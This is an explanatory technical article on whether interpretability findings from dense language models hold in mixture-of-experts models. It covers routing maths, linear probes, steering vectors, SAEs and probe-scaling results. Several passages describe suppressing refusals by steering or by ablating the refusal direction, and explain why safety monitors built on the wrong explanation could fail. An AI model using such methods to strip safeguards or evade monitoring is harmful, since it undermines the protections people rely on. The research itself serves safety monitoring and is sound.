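# Whether interpretability findings from dense language models hold in mixture-of-experts models

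## How a mixture-of-experts layer differs from a dense one

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through the same full feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces some or all of those networks with sets of smaller ones, called experts, and sends each token through only a few experts in each set.

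Interpretability research studies what a network represents internally, for instance whether it detects that a request is harmful and which part of the computation then leads to a refusal. Researchers developed most of the methods on dense models, but many large models with downloadable weights now use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, part of a series Alibaba's Qwen team released in February 2026, uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters per token, according to the model card *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). If findings from dense models don't hold in MoE models, monitoring tools and safety arguments that rely on those findings will fail there too.

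### The residual stream and the dense block

Inside a transformer each token has a running vector, the residual stream. Every block computes an update from the stream and adds it back. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write one layer as

$$r^{(l+1)} = r^{(l)} + \Delta r_{\text{attn}} + \Delta r_{\text{ffn}}$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the stream entering layer $l$ and the other two terms are the updates from attention and from the feed-forward block. The stream at the last layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything that any block has added on the way. Models usually rescale the vector before a block reads it. In the two gpt-oss models, for example, a normalisation step precedes each attention and each MoE block, as described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

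The textbook feed-forward block, which *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets beside its MoE counterpart, is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2 \cdot \text{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the input $x$ into an intermediate vector, which is usually longer than $x$. ReLU then sets the negative entries to zero, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the width of the stream. Recent models mostly use a gated variant, SwiGLU, which computes the intermediate vector $\mathbf{h} = \text{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x$ and outputs $W_{\text{down}}\mathbf{h}$. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The entries of $\mathbf{h}$ are the block's neurons. Each neuron adds its own column of $W_{\text{down}}$ to the stream, scaled by its activation.

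Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by storing them along nearly perpendicular directions. Most current methods therefore analyze directions in a vector space rather than single neurons.

### One token through an MoE layer

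An MoE layer leaves the attention block and the residual stream as they are and changes only the feed-forward step. It has $N$ experts $E_1, \dots, E_N$, each a feed-forward network with its own weights, and a router, which is a small learned network. The output is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

The router first scores each expert for the current token. In most of the models discussed here, the router is a single linear map, so each expert has its own direction in residual stream space, and its score is the dot product of that direction with $x$. The layer then keeps the $k$ highest-scoring experts, converts their scores into positive gate weights $g_i$, and skips the rest, whose gate weights are zero. The selected experts process $x$, and the layer sums their outputs, weighted by $g_i$. The sum $y$ goes into the residual stream, as a dense block's output would.

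Take a toy layer with four experts, two of them selected, and a stream only two numbers wide. The token arrives as $x = (2, 1)$. Let the four router directions be $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(-1, 1)$ and $(0.5, -1)$. The scores are then 2, 1, −1 and 0, so experts 1 and 2 run. A softmax over their two scores (raise $e$ to each score, then divide by the total) gives gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose that expert 1 outputs $(0.5, -1)$ and expert 2 outputs $(2, 1)$. Then

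$$y = 0.73 \cdot (0.5, -1) + 0.27 \cdot (2, 1) \approx (0.90, -0.46)$$

and, leaving normalisation aside, the token continues to the next layer as $(2.90, 0.54)$. Experts 3 and 4 have contributed nothing.

If the second entry of the token drops from 1 to 0.45, the scores become 2, 0.45, −1.55 and 0.55, and expert 4 replaces expert 2. At the point where those two scores cross, both experts would get the same gate weight, but their outputs differ, so $y$ jumps. A dense block has no such jumps, because a small enough change in its input always makes a small change in its output. Each MoE layer selects experts separately for each token, so one sentence can pass through many combinations of experts. Choosing 2 experts out of 8 gives 28 possible pairs per layer, and choosing 8 out of 128 gives about 1.4 trillion possible sets.

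Models differ in how they convert scores into gate weights. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes the method used in the worked example, which applies a softmax to the selected scores alone so that the weights add up to 1; gpt-oss does the same. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) applies the softmax to the scores of all the experts and then drops the unselected ones. In the toy layer, this leaves weights of 0.64 and 0.24, so the output keeps its direction but is about 12 percent shorter. The size of this reduction varies from token to token. DeepSeek-V3 passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1, and then divides each selected value by the total of the selected values. The same scores would give weights of 0.55 and 0.45 and an output of about $(1.18, -0.09)$, which points in a visibly different direction.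 The same gate weight can therefore mean different things in different models.

Some designs add a shared expert, which every token uses regardless of the router's scores. In the formula given in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, the shared expert's output is added to the sum without a gate weight. Developers disagree about whether shared experts help. Muennighoff and colleagues found them ineffective, and *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built on a scaled-down Qwen3 layout, reports slower inference with no measured gain in quality. The Qwen team left shared experts out of Qwen3 but put one back in Qwen3.5. An interpretability study that looks for important experts by counting how often the router selects them cannot find a shared one, because its count is the same on every prompt.

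Training also pushes the experts towards equal use, since routing can otherwise collapse onto a few of them. The common method, which OLMoE uses, is to add a penalty for uneven assignment to the training objective. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a bias for each expert, lowering it after every training step for overloaded experts and raising it for underloaded ones. The bias affects which $k$ experts the layer picks but not how it computes their gate weights, so an expert can be selected because of its bias and still receive a small weight.

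The evidence is mixed on whether experts specialise by subject, as their name suggests. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each expert was selected in the first, middle and last layers of Mixtral, and found nearly the same distribution for physics and mathematics papers from arXiv, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The patterns they found looked more like syntax. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, and in the middle layer neighbouring tokens shared their first-choice expert 24 to 28 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent by chance. DeepSeek-AI compared two of its own 16-billion-parameter models and saw clearer specialisation by domain in the one that balanced load across experts with biases than in the one that used a penalty. The degree of specialisation therefore seems to depend partly on how the developer balances the load.

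### The models

An MoE model has two parameter counts. Total parameters are all the model's weights and determine how much memory it takes. Active parameters are the weights used for one token, and computation per token is roughly proportional to their number. Most of the difference between the two counts comes from the experts. Each Mixtral expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or about 176 million weights. The eight experts in each of 32 layers account for about 45 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters, and the two selected per layer account for about 11 billion of its 13 billion active parameters. The router is much smaller. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a linear router for 128 experts on a stream 2,048 numbers wide has about 262,000 weights per layer, which adds up to about 0.04 percent of the model over all 48 layers.

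The counts below come mainly from the developers' own reports, including the Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The exact parameter figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). The sizes and layer count for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B come from Yap's *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), and Qwen's model card lists the same expert counts. The routing ratio is the number of selected experts divided by the number available, excluding shared experts. A lower ratio means sparser routing.

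| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Layers | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Routing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47B | 13B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.9B | 1.3B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9B | 3.6B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 3.3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 0.063 |
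| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B | about 3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 61 (first 3 dense) | 256 | 8 | 1 | 0.031 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, starts from the DeepSeek-V3 base model and keeps its layout. Sarvam-30B and Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B also come up later. The names usually include rounded parameter counts, but the order varies. In "26B-A4B", the total comes first and an A marks the active count, while in OLMoE's "1B-7B", the active count comes first.

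Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models differ from dense ones in more than their routing. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, three out of every four layers use a recurrent mechanism, Gated DeltaNet, in place of standard attention. If a method works on an ordinary dense transformer but fails on this model, the experts may not be the reason. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because its dense and MoE models share the same basic architecture. Even within that family, it is easy to overlook the width of the residual stream, the vector that some interpretability tools read. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) reports that the stream in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 2,048 numbers, as many as in the dense Qwen3-1.7B and half as many as in the dense Qwen3-8B.

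### Four tools for reading and changing activations

Activations are the vectors that a model computes as it runs, as opposed to the weights, which stay fixed after training.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. A researcher collects activations from texts that have some property and texts that lack it, fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ separates the two groups, and tests the result on held-out examples. Researchers usually probe the residual stream between layers, where the procedure is the same for dense and MoE models. They can also probe the neurons inside a block, but there the procedure differs because an expert has activations only for the tokens that reached it. Herbst and colleagues therefore train and test each expert's probes on those tokens alone. High probe accuracy shows that the information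 is present but does not establish that the model uses it.

A steering vector writes. During generation, software adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activation at a chosen layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. The vector $v$ is often the mean activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus the mean on prompts that do not. Some researchers, including Yap, derive it from a probe's weights instead. Researchers normally add the scaled vector to the residual stream, so every later block receives the altered activations, including the later routers in an MoE model.

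Directional ablation removes something instead of adding it. Given a direction $\hat{r}$ of length 1, it subtracts from an activation $h$ the projection of $h$ on that direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

With the toy token $h = (2.90, 0.54)$ and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$, the dot product is 2.17 and ablation gives about $(1.60, -1.20)$, which has no component along $\hat{r}$. The component perpendicular to $\hat{r}$ doesn't change. Unlike steering by a fixed amount, ablation changes some tokens more than others, and it leaves an activation with no component along $\hat{r}$ as it was. Ablation too usually acts on the residual stream, and it removes only what earlier blocks have already written there, so a later block can write the same component back. It is best known as a test of whether the refusal direction, the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts,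 causes refusals.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trained dictionary of directions. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large set, in the hope that single entries will be easier to interpret than single neurons. In the version that Yap uses, the encoder computes

$$\mathbf{z} = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}))\big)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}$. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a feature, TopK keeps only the largest few of them, and training makes $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close to $\mathbf{x}$ as it can. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* for Qwen3-30B-A3B have either about 32,000 features with 50 active at a time or about 128,000 with 100 active, and there is a separate SAE for every layer. An SAE reads an activation, but a feature's decoder direction can also serve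 as a steering vector, so the same dictionary can be used for writing. Those SAEs, like Yap's, sit on the residual stream. By that point the layer has already added the selected experts' outputs together and merged them with everything earlier layers wrote, so the vector an SAE takes apart carries no labels showing which expert supplied which part.

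## What it means for a finding to carry over

Researchers who report that a method works on MoE models may mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that the procedure still works, for example that a probe still classifies held-out texts or a steering vector still pushes behaviour in the intended direction. A stronger claim is that the effect and its side effects are similar in size, so that steering changes behaviour as much as it does in a dense model and does no more damage to the rest of the output. A third claim is that the explanation is the same, meaning that the same kinds of component produce the effect. The fourth is that the safety conclusion people drew from the dense result still holds, for example that a monitor on the residual stream will catch certain requests.

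A procedure and its measured effect can carry over to an MoE model even when the explanation for the effect does not. Suppose a dense model refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts, and ablating its refusal direction cuts that to 10. Further tests show that the feed-forward block in layer 15 writes most of that direction into the residual stream. An MoE model from the same family also refuses 95 of the prompts, and ablation cuts that to 12. But when researchers switch off the experts in layer 15 one at a time, refusals hardly change, because attention blocks and several dozen experts across many layers each write a small part of the direction. The explanation from the dense model is therefore wrong for the MoE model. The ablation result still supports the conclusion that refusal is fragile, but a plan to detect tampering by monitoring the feed-forward block in layer 15 would fail because it relied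 on that explanation.

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, suppressed refusals in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE with a vector computed from a whole layer's output, as earlier researchers had done in dense models. The layer-level result therefore carried over, but a vector from a single expert at the same location recovered only 54 percent of the effect on average.

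### The case for transfer

The argument for expecting findings to carry over is that an MoE model keeps the dense model's residual stream, and its blocks still add their outputs to it. Probes and steering vectors usually act on that stream, so on this view they don't act on the part of the model that differs.

All three premises are true by design, but they show only that a researcher can run the procedure. To conclude that it will work, one must also assume that, after training, MoE models represent concepts as directions in the residual stream and that their later layers respond to a shift along such a direction about as smoothly as a dense model's layers do.

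Experts plausibly write a given concept along a shared direction, because later blocks receive only the experts' summed output. If twenty experts each used an unrelated direction for the same concept, those blocks would have to detect twenty directions instead of one, so training should favour a common one. The assumption of a smooth response is much easier to dispute.

### The case against

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2025) proves that an MoE layer's output can jump only where two router scores tie. A steering vector can cause such a jump by pushing a token across a tie.

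Take a layer with four experts, two selected, and router scores of (2.0, 1.4, 1.3, 0.1). Experts 1 and 2 run, with gate weights of 0.65 and 0.35 from a softmax over their two scores. Now add a steering vector upstream that shifts the scores by (0, −0.1, +0.1, 0). The new scores are (2.0, 1.3, 1.4, 0.1), so expert 3 replaces expert 2. The gate weights are still 0.65 and 0.35, but one of them now applies to a different network. To see the effect on the output, let experts 1, 2 and 3 output $(0.5, -1)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, and ignore the small change that steering makes to those outputs:

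| Share of the steering vector added | Router scores | Experts that run | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2.0, 1.40, 1.30, 0.1) | 1 and 2 | (1.03, −0.29) |
| 40 percent | (2.0, 1.36, 1.34, 0.1) | 1 and 2 | (1.02, −0.31) |
| all | (2.0, 1.30, 1.40, 0.1) | 1 and 3 | (−0.03, 0.06) |

The output barely changes at 40 percent strength, but at full strength it loses nearly everything it would have added to the residual stream. Extrapolating from measurements at low strength would therefore greatly underestimate the effect at full strength.

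*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) shows that the same experts run if every score moves by less than half the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected one. Here the gap is 0.1, so shifts of 0.04 can't cause a swap. Shifts of 0.1 can, but they don't always. For example, adding 0.1 to all four scores would leave their order unchanged.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note in *RARE* that adding a vector leaves a linear router's scores unchanged if the vector has a dot product of zero with every expert's router direction. Many vectors meet this condition at any one layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 router directions per layer in a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide, so a randomly chosen vector would have only about a sixteenth of its squared length in the space those directions span. Across all 48 layers, however, there are 6,144 router directions, three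 times the width of the stream, and together they can span all of it. A vector that doesn't change one router's scores will therefore probably change another's. Later blocks also transform whatever the vector changes.

Another objection is that training adjusts an expert only on the tokens the router sends to it, and Tran and colleagues point out that nothing constrains its behaviour on other inputs. If steering sends an expert a token unlike any it has handled, the output could be almost anything. Dividing tokens among experts also makes each expert harder to study, because it leaves less data for each one. Herbst and colleagues started from 5,000 tokens per concept for their probes. If a layer selects 8 of 128 experts for each token and uses them evenly, each expert receives about 310 of those tokens. Because routing depends on content, the real number may be far lower or higher.

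Mixture-of-experts models also have many more components to test. A researcher looking for the feed-forward block that causes a behaviour in a 48-layer dense model has 48 candidates. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and DeepSeek-V3 has 14,848 routed ones. A test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would flag about 300 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B even if none of them caused the behaviour. Testing its experts in pairs, in case one can stand in for another, would take nearly 19 million comparisons.

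These objections threaten different claims. Discontinuous routing is a problem for claims about steering and ablation, mainly claims about how large their effects are and what side effects they have. It doesn't directly affect probes, because they change nothing in the model. The other two objections hardly affect tools that read or edit the residual stream, but they make explanations in terms of experts harder to establish.

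### How much steering changes routing in practice

Zhang and colleagues used cosine distance to compare Mixtral's router scores with and without a steering vector. This distance is zero when the two lists of scores are proportional and grows as they diverge. It mostly grew with depth, from 0.038 in layer 17 to a peak of 0.119 in layer 27, and stayed near 0.1 in the last few layers.

They did not report how many experts changed, and that number can't be worked out from cosine distance. The swap in the worked example corresponds to a distance of only 0.001, while raising expert 1's score from 2.0 to 4.0 would give a distance of 0.05 without changing which experts are selected. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) makes the same point about errors in predicted router inputs, noting that an error that is harmless for a token with a wide gap can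 change the experts for a token close to a tie. A direct measurement would count, for each layer and token, how many selected experts differ between the steered and unsteered runs.

A more informative test is to steer the model while forcing it to use the experts it would have used without steering. When Zhang and colleagues did this on Mixtral, the average success rate of four existing steering methods rose from 9.5 to 51.8 percent, which suggests that changed routing had been blocking much of the effect. Marbut and colleagues, however, describe their layer-level steering as "uninhibited" by routing. It succeeded on 65 to 95 percent of prompts across three models, including Mixtral, with no correction for routing. The two teams used different steering methods and judges. Marbut and colleagues also chose their vectors partly for leaving the model's ordinary predictions intact, which may have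 excluded the vectors that disrupt routing most. Routing changes can probably make a steering vector ineffective, but don't always do so.

Research on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, gives a better idea of what swapped experts do. In *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, Gu (2026) simulated 4-bit storage of the keys and values that attention keeps from earlier tokens. Gu ran OLMoE this way twice, once letting the router choose experts freely and once using the experts and gate weights from a clean run. Changed routing accounted for about 31 percent of the added prediction error. A little over half of that share fell on tokens whose experts had changed only in earlier layers. This fits *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), which describes hard routing as a feedback loop in which a swapped expert alters the token's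 state, which then changes later routing scores.

Some swaps helped the prediction and others hurt it, and the effects almost cancelled. Gu describes the work as a pilot, and a check with real 4-bit storage was too noisy to confirm the 31 percent. The work may also understate the problem for steering. Rounding errors push different tokens in different directions, but a steering vector pushes every token the same way, so there is less reason to expect its swaps to cancel.

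Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested how much the choice of experts matters on its own. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they added a bias to chosen experts' router scores without editing the token's own vector. In one experiment, they took a colon that introduces a type in Python code and promoted the experts that usually process colons in clock times. The share of digits in the continuation rose from 9 to 79 percent, compared with 2 percent when they promoted random experts. In a similar test with topics, promoting the experts that process Chinese words about religion raised the probability of English religious words from 0.0012 to 0.0083, but had little effect on the text the model wrote.

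An expert's effect depends heavily on its gate weight. The bias gave the promoted expert a weight of about 0.96, compared with 0.42 for a naturally top-ranked expert. At a nominal weight of one eighth, the religion expert had no measurable effect. An expert that only just enters a set of eight has the lowest weight of the eight, which can't exceed one eighth if the weights add up to 1. One swap at the boundary therefore probably has little effect in a model like Qwen3-30B-A3B, and steering would have to cause many swaps, across layers and tokens, to do serious damage. Mixtral selects only two experts, so a single swap can matter more because the lower-ranked expert can have a weight of up to one half.

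### Routers and experts learn from the same tokens

The worked example treated the router's scores and the experts' outputs as unrelated, which real training does not quite allow. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, start from the gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes each weight. Suppose the router sends a token with vector $x$ to expert $i$. Let $\mathbf{r}_i$ be that expert's router direction and $\mathbf{w}_{i,k}$ one row of the matrix $W_{\text{gate}}$ inside the expert. The gradients of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ are

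$$\nabla_{\mathbf{r}_i}\mathcal{L} = \gamma_i\, x, \qquad \nabla_{\mathbf{w}_{i,k}}\mathcal{L} = \delta_{i,k}\, x$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\delta_{i,k}$ are single numbers. Both sets of weights therefore move along the same vector $x$, by different amounts and possibly in opposite directions. Over many tokens, each becomes a weighted sum of the tokens that went to that expert. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling. They note that AdamW, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately, weakens the argument: the shared history makes alignment likely but doesn't guarantee it.

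To test the idea, they ran OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 Wikipedia titles and recorded, for each selected expert, the router's score and the size of the expert's internal response before its nonlinearity. Higher scores went with larger responses in all three models. Selected experts responded more strongly than unselected ones in every layer of OLMoE, but in the other two models the difference depended on which of the expert's two input matrices they measured.

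An intervention suggests that experts use this information. Ahrac and colleagues removed from each selected expert's input the component along that expert's router direction, while keeping the selection and gate weights fixed. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times the median increase from removing each of 32 control directions. But the router direction was the most damaging of the 33 to remove in only one layer, so experts also depend on other directions.

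The load-balancing method affects the coupling. A penalty for uneven expert use sends a gradient along $x$ to every router direction, including those of experts that did not process the token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two billion-parameter models that differed only in how they balanced load. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router directions was about 0.6 with the penalty and between 0.13 and 0.32 with selection biases instead.

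The coupling between routers and experts can help or hinder transfer. Two experts with nearly equal scores for a token have probably both trained on similar tokens, so replacing one with the other may do less harm than in the worked example, where their outputs were far apart. None of these studies measured that directly. But a steering vector that points along an expert's router direction will tend both to bring that expert in and to change how strongly its neurons respond. Ahrac and colleagues replaced the learned router with running averages of the tokens each expert had processed, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.6 percent. If router directions are close to average activations, they resemble steering vectors, which researchers often compute as differences between average activations, so steering vectors that also affect routing may be common. It may then be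 misleading to attribute an effect to the router or the expert alone, because training has tied the two together.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Comparing an MoE model with a dense one means choosing which dense one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, three reasonable rules pick three different partners from the same family:

| Matching rule | Dense partner | Main remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Qwen3-4B | The MoE model has nearly 8 times as many parameters in total |
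| Total parameters | Qwen3-32B | The dense model uses about 10 times as many parameters per token |
| Width of the residual stream | Qwen3-1.7B | The MoE model is larger on both counts |

The choice of dense model for comparison can decide the result. If probes make fewer errors in larger models, the MoE model could easily look better than Qwen3-4B and worse than Qwen3-32B just because of its size. A result better than both or worse than both would be stronger evidence that routing matters. Herbst and colleagues match models on active parameters, and also compare OLMoE with the dense OLMo-7B to check that total parameters don't explain their findings. This design is sensible, though OLMoE and OLMo-7B differ widely in computation per token.

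Models can also be matched on training compute, which is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by training tokens. An MoE model with the same total parameters and compute as a dense one therefore has to train on more tokens, about five times as many if a fifth of its parameters are active. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, met this problem when they compared prediction quality, and dealt with it by having the MoE models reuse data. At about 2 billion parameters, their MoE models did best with around 20 percent active, and at that level they beat the dense baseline. If an interpretability study matches compute without reusing data, cleaner representations in the MoE model might come from the extra text.

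The interventions also need to be matched in strength, since adding a vector of the same length is a stronger intervention in a model with smaller activations. Athmaram and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they applied their method to four MoE models, and concluded that such comparisons should hold the promoted expert's gate weight fixed.

Even a well-matched pair can differ in ways that look like effects of routing:

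- Reasoning traces. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can reconsider a request along the way, which gives refusal more than one place to happen. The dense partner should reason too.
- Hybrid attention. To separate the effect of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's recurrent layers from that of its experts, the dense partner should have the same recurrent layers.
- Quantization. Rounding disturbs every model, but only in an MoE model can it also change which experts run. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gu recovered about 41 percent of the damage from his simulated 4-bit storage by restoring the clean routing. Both models should run at full precision.
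- Training data. What a model refuses depends heavily on the examples its developer trained it on. Two models from different developers may differ in refusal for that reason alone.

The cleanest design would train a dense and an MoE model on the same data with the same procedure. Li and colleagues have released checkpoints for nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with 7 billion. Researchers could use them to settle many questions about probes and feature dictionaries. But the checkpoints come from pretraining experiments, so researchers studying refusal would first have to give both kinds of model the same safety training.

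## Reading concepts from the residual stream with linear probes

Probes don't cause the expert swaps that complicate steering, but a safety team can't assume that a probe will be as accurate on an MoE model as on a dense one. Probes tend to be more accurate on larger models, and it isn't clear whether an MoE model's size should be measured by its total or active parameters.

### How accuracy depends on size in dense models

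The most direct evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), a study mainly of dense models. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models (models without chat or safety training) from five dense families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used between 32 and one million labelled examples.

Only one of their six tasks, telling true statements from false ones, matters for the MoE comparison. They built it from pairs of statements that differ only in the answer. For example, the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with a false one that names the Marine Corps. Every false answer is true of somebody else, so no single word reveals the label. This precaution matters because a classifier that used only which words appeared reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00 on 14 public safety datasets.

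AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Wu and Wei work with the probe error, $E = 1 - \text{AUROC}$, so an error of 0.05 means that the probe ranks 5 percent of such pairs the wrong way round. Their simpler probe is a logistic regression on the residual stream at one layer, read at the last token of the prompt. With plenty of labels, its error follows a power law in model size:

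$$E(N) = A N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, $A$ is the predicted error at one billion, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the error falls. The formula has no constant term, so it predicts that the error approaches zero as models grow. Fitting more flexible formulas with a constant term to the Qwen2.5 models gives a constant at or very near zero.

The exponent differs widely between families. Doubling model size multiplies the error by 0.72 in Qwen3.5 and 0.73 in Gemma 4, but by 0.82 in Qwen2.5 and 0.96 in Ministral 3. MoE models therefore need to be compared with dense models from the same family.

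### Two MoE models beside their dense families

In an appendix, Wu and Wei run the last-token probe on five MoE base models. Only two of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, belong to one of the dense families. The results come from one task, one type of probe and one million labels, and the paper's main text does not use them.

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Dense line at the total size | 0.028 (34.7B) | 0.056 (25.8B) |
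| Measured error of the MoE model | 0.044 | 0.071 |
| Dense line at the active size | 0.089 (3B) | 0.131 (4B) |

Size alone could explain the errors of both MoE models, which fall between those predicted for a dense model with the same active parameters and one with the same total parameters. Each MoE model has about half the error predicted from its active parameters. Compared with the prediction from total parameters, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ranks 57 percent more pairs wrongly and Gemma 4 26B-A4B ranks 27 percent more wrongly.

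The other three models show that the model family matters. Kimi-Linear 48B-A3B has an error of 0.092, Nemotron-3 Nano 30B-A3B 0.058 and Nemotron-3.5 Lightning 30B-A3B 0.070. The Qwen model's error is 0.044, though all four have about 3 billion active parameters. Total size doesn't explain the spread either, since the largest of the four has the highest error.

### The equivalent dense size

The power law can convert each measured error into the size of a dense model that would have the same error. Let $E_{\text{total}}$ be the dense line's value at the MoE model's total size $N_{\text{total}}$, and $E_{\text{MoE}}$ the measured error. Solving the power law for size gives

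$$N_{\text{eq}} = N_{\text{total}} \left(\frac{E_{\text{total}}}{E_{\text{MoE}}}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The fitted exponents for this probe are 0.468 for Qwen3.5 and 0.457 for Gemma 4, so

$$N_{\text{eq}}^{\text{Qwen}} = 34.7 \times \left(\frac{0.028}{0.044}\right)^{1/0.468} = 34.7 \times 0.38 \approx 13$$

$$N_{\text{eq}}^{\text{Gemma}} = 25.8 \times \left(\frac{0.056}{0.071}\right)^{1/0.457} = 25.8 \times 0.59 \approx 15$$

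in billions of parameters. Starting from the active sizes instead gives nearly the same answers.

Wu and Wei conclude that an MoE model probes like a dense one "somewhat smaller than its total size". This understates the gap for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose equivalent size is 38 percent of its total. They also describe both models as nearer their total than their active size, which is true on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the Qwen model's equivalent size of 13 billion parameters is nearer its active size, at 10 billion above it and 22 billion below the total, and the Gemma model's 15 billion is about halfway between its active and total sizes.

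Both figures are rough because the dense models don't sit exactly on their lines. The largest distance from the line is 0.012 in Qwen3.5 and 0.018 in Gemma 4. If the lines were off by that much near the MoE models' errors, the equivalent sizes could be from 8 to 26 billion parameters for Qwen and from 9 to 29 billion for Gemma. The upper limit for Gemma exceeds the MoE model's total size. Deviations that large are probably more common among small models, where the errors are larger.

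A long extrapolation also weakens the Qwen comparison. The value of 0.028 is for 34.7 billion parameters, but the largest dense Qwen3.5 base model in the study has 9 billion. The equivalent size depends less on extrapolation, because the line crosses 0.044 not far beyond 9 billion. The Gemma figure needs no extrapolation, because the dense Gemma models go up to 31 billion.

The dense, chat-trained Qwen3.5-27B provides a partial check. Its error is 0.036, while the line for base models predicts 0.032, so the formula would assign it an equivalent size of about 21 billion parameters instead of its actual 27 billion. Chat training does not obviously explain the difference, since it lowered the error in both Qwen2.5 and OLMo-3. The Qwen line may be too low at large sizes, in which case the MoE model's true equivalent size is somewhat above 13 billion.

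### Why neither parameter count may be the right one

Wu and Wei write that the question of which parameter count to use in the power law "remains open". One answer may not hold for every concept. A probe can't detect whether Bruce Darnell served in the Army unless the model has stored that fact, so the error on this task depends on both how many facts the model has stored and how clearly its activations represent them. If experts store many of a model's facts, a large total size should help on this task in particular. Recognising a harmful request depends less on obscure facts, so the equivalent size for that task could well be different. The appendix covers only truth, so its results can't show whether it is.

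Parameter count may also be a proxy for the width of the residual stream. With a larger probe that reads every layer, width predicted truth errors on left-out models slightly better than parameter count did across the five dense families. Dense models usually get wider as they grow, so the two are hard to separate. MoE models would be a good test because Qwen3-30B-A3B's residual stream is no wider than that of the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

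The error also depends on training length. In OLMo-3 7B, it fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first training stage, and the released base model has an error of 0.111. Any difference in training text between an MoE model and its dense relatives could therefore shift the equivalent size.

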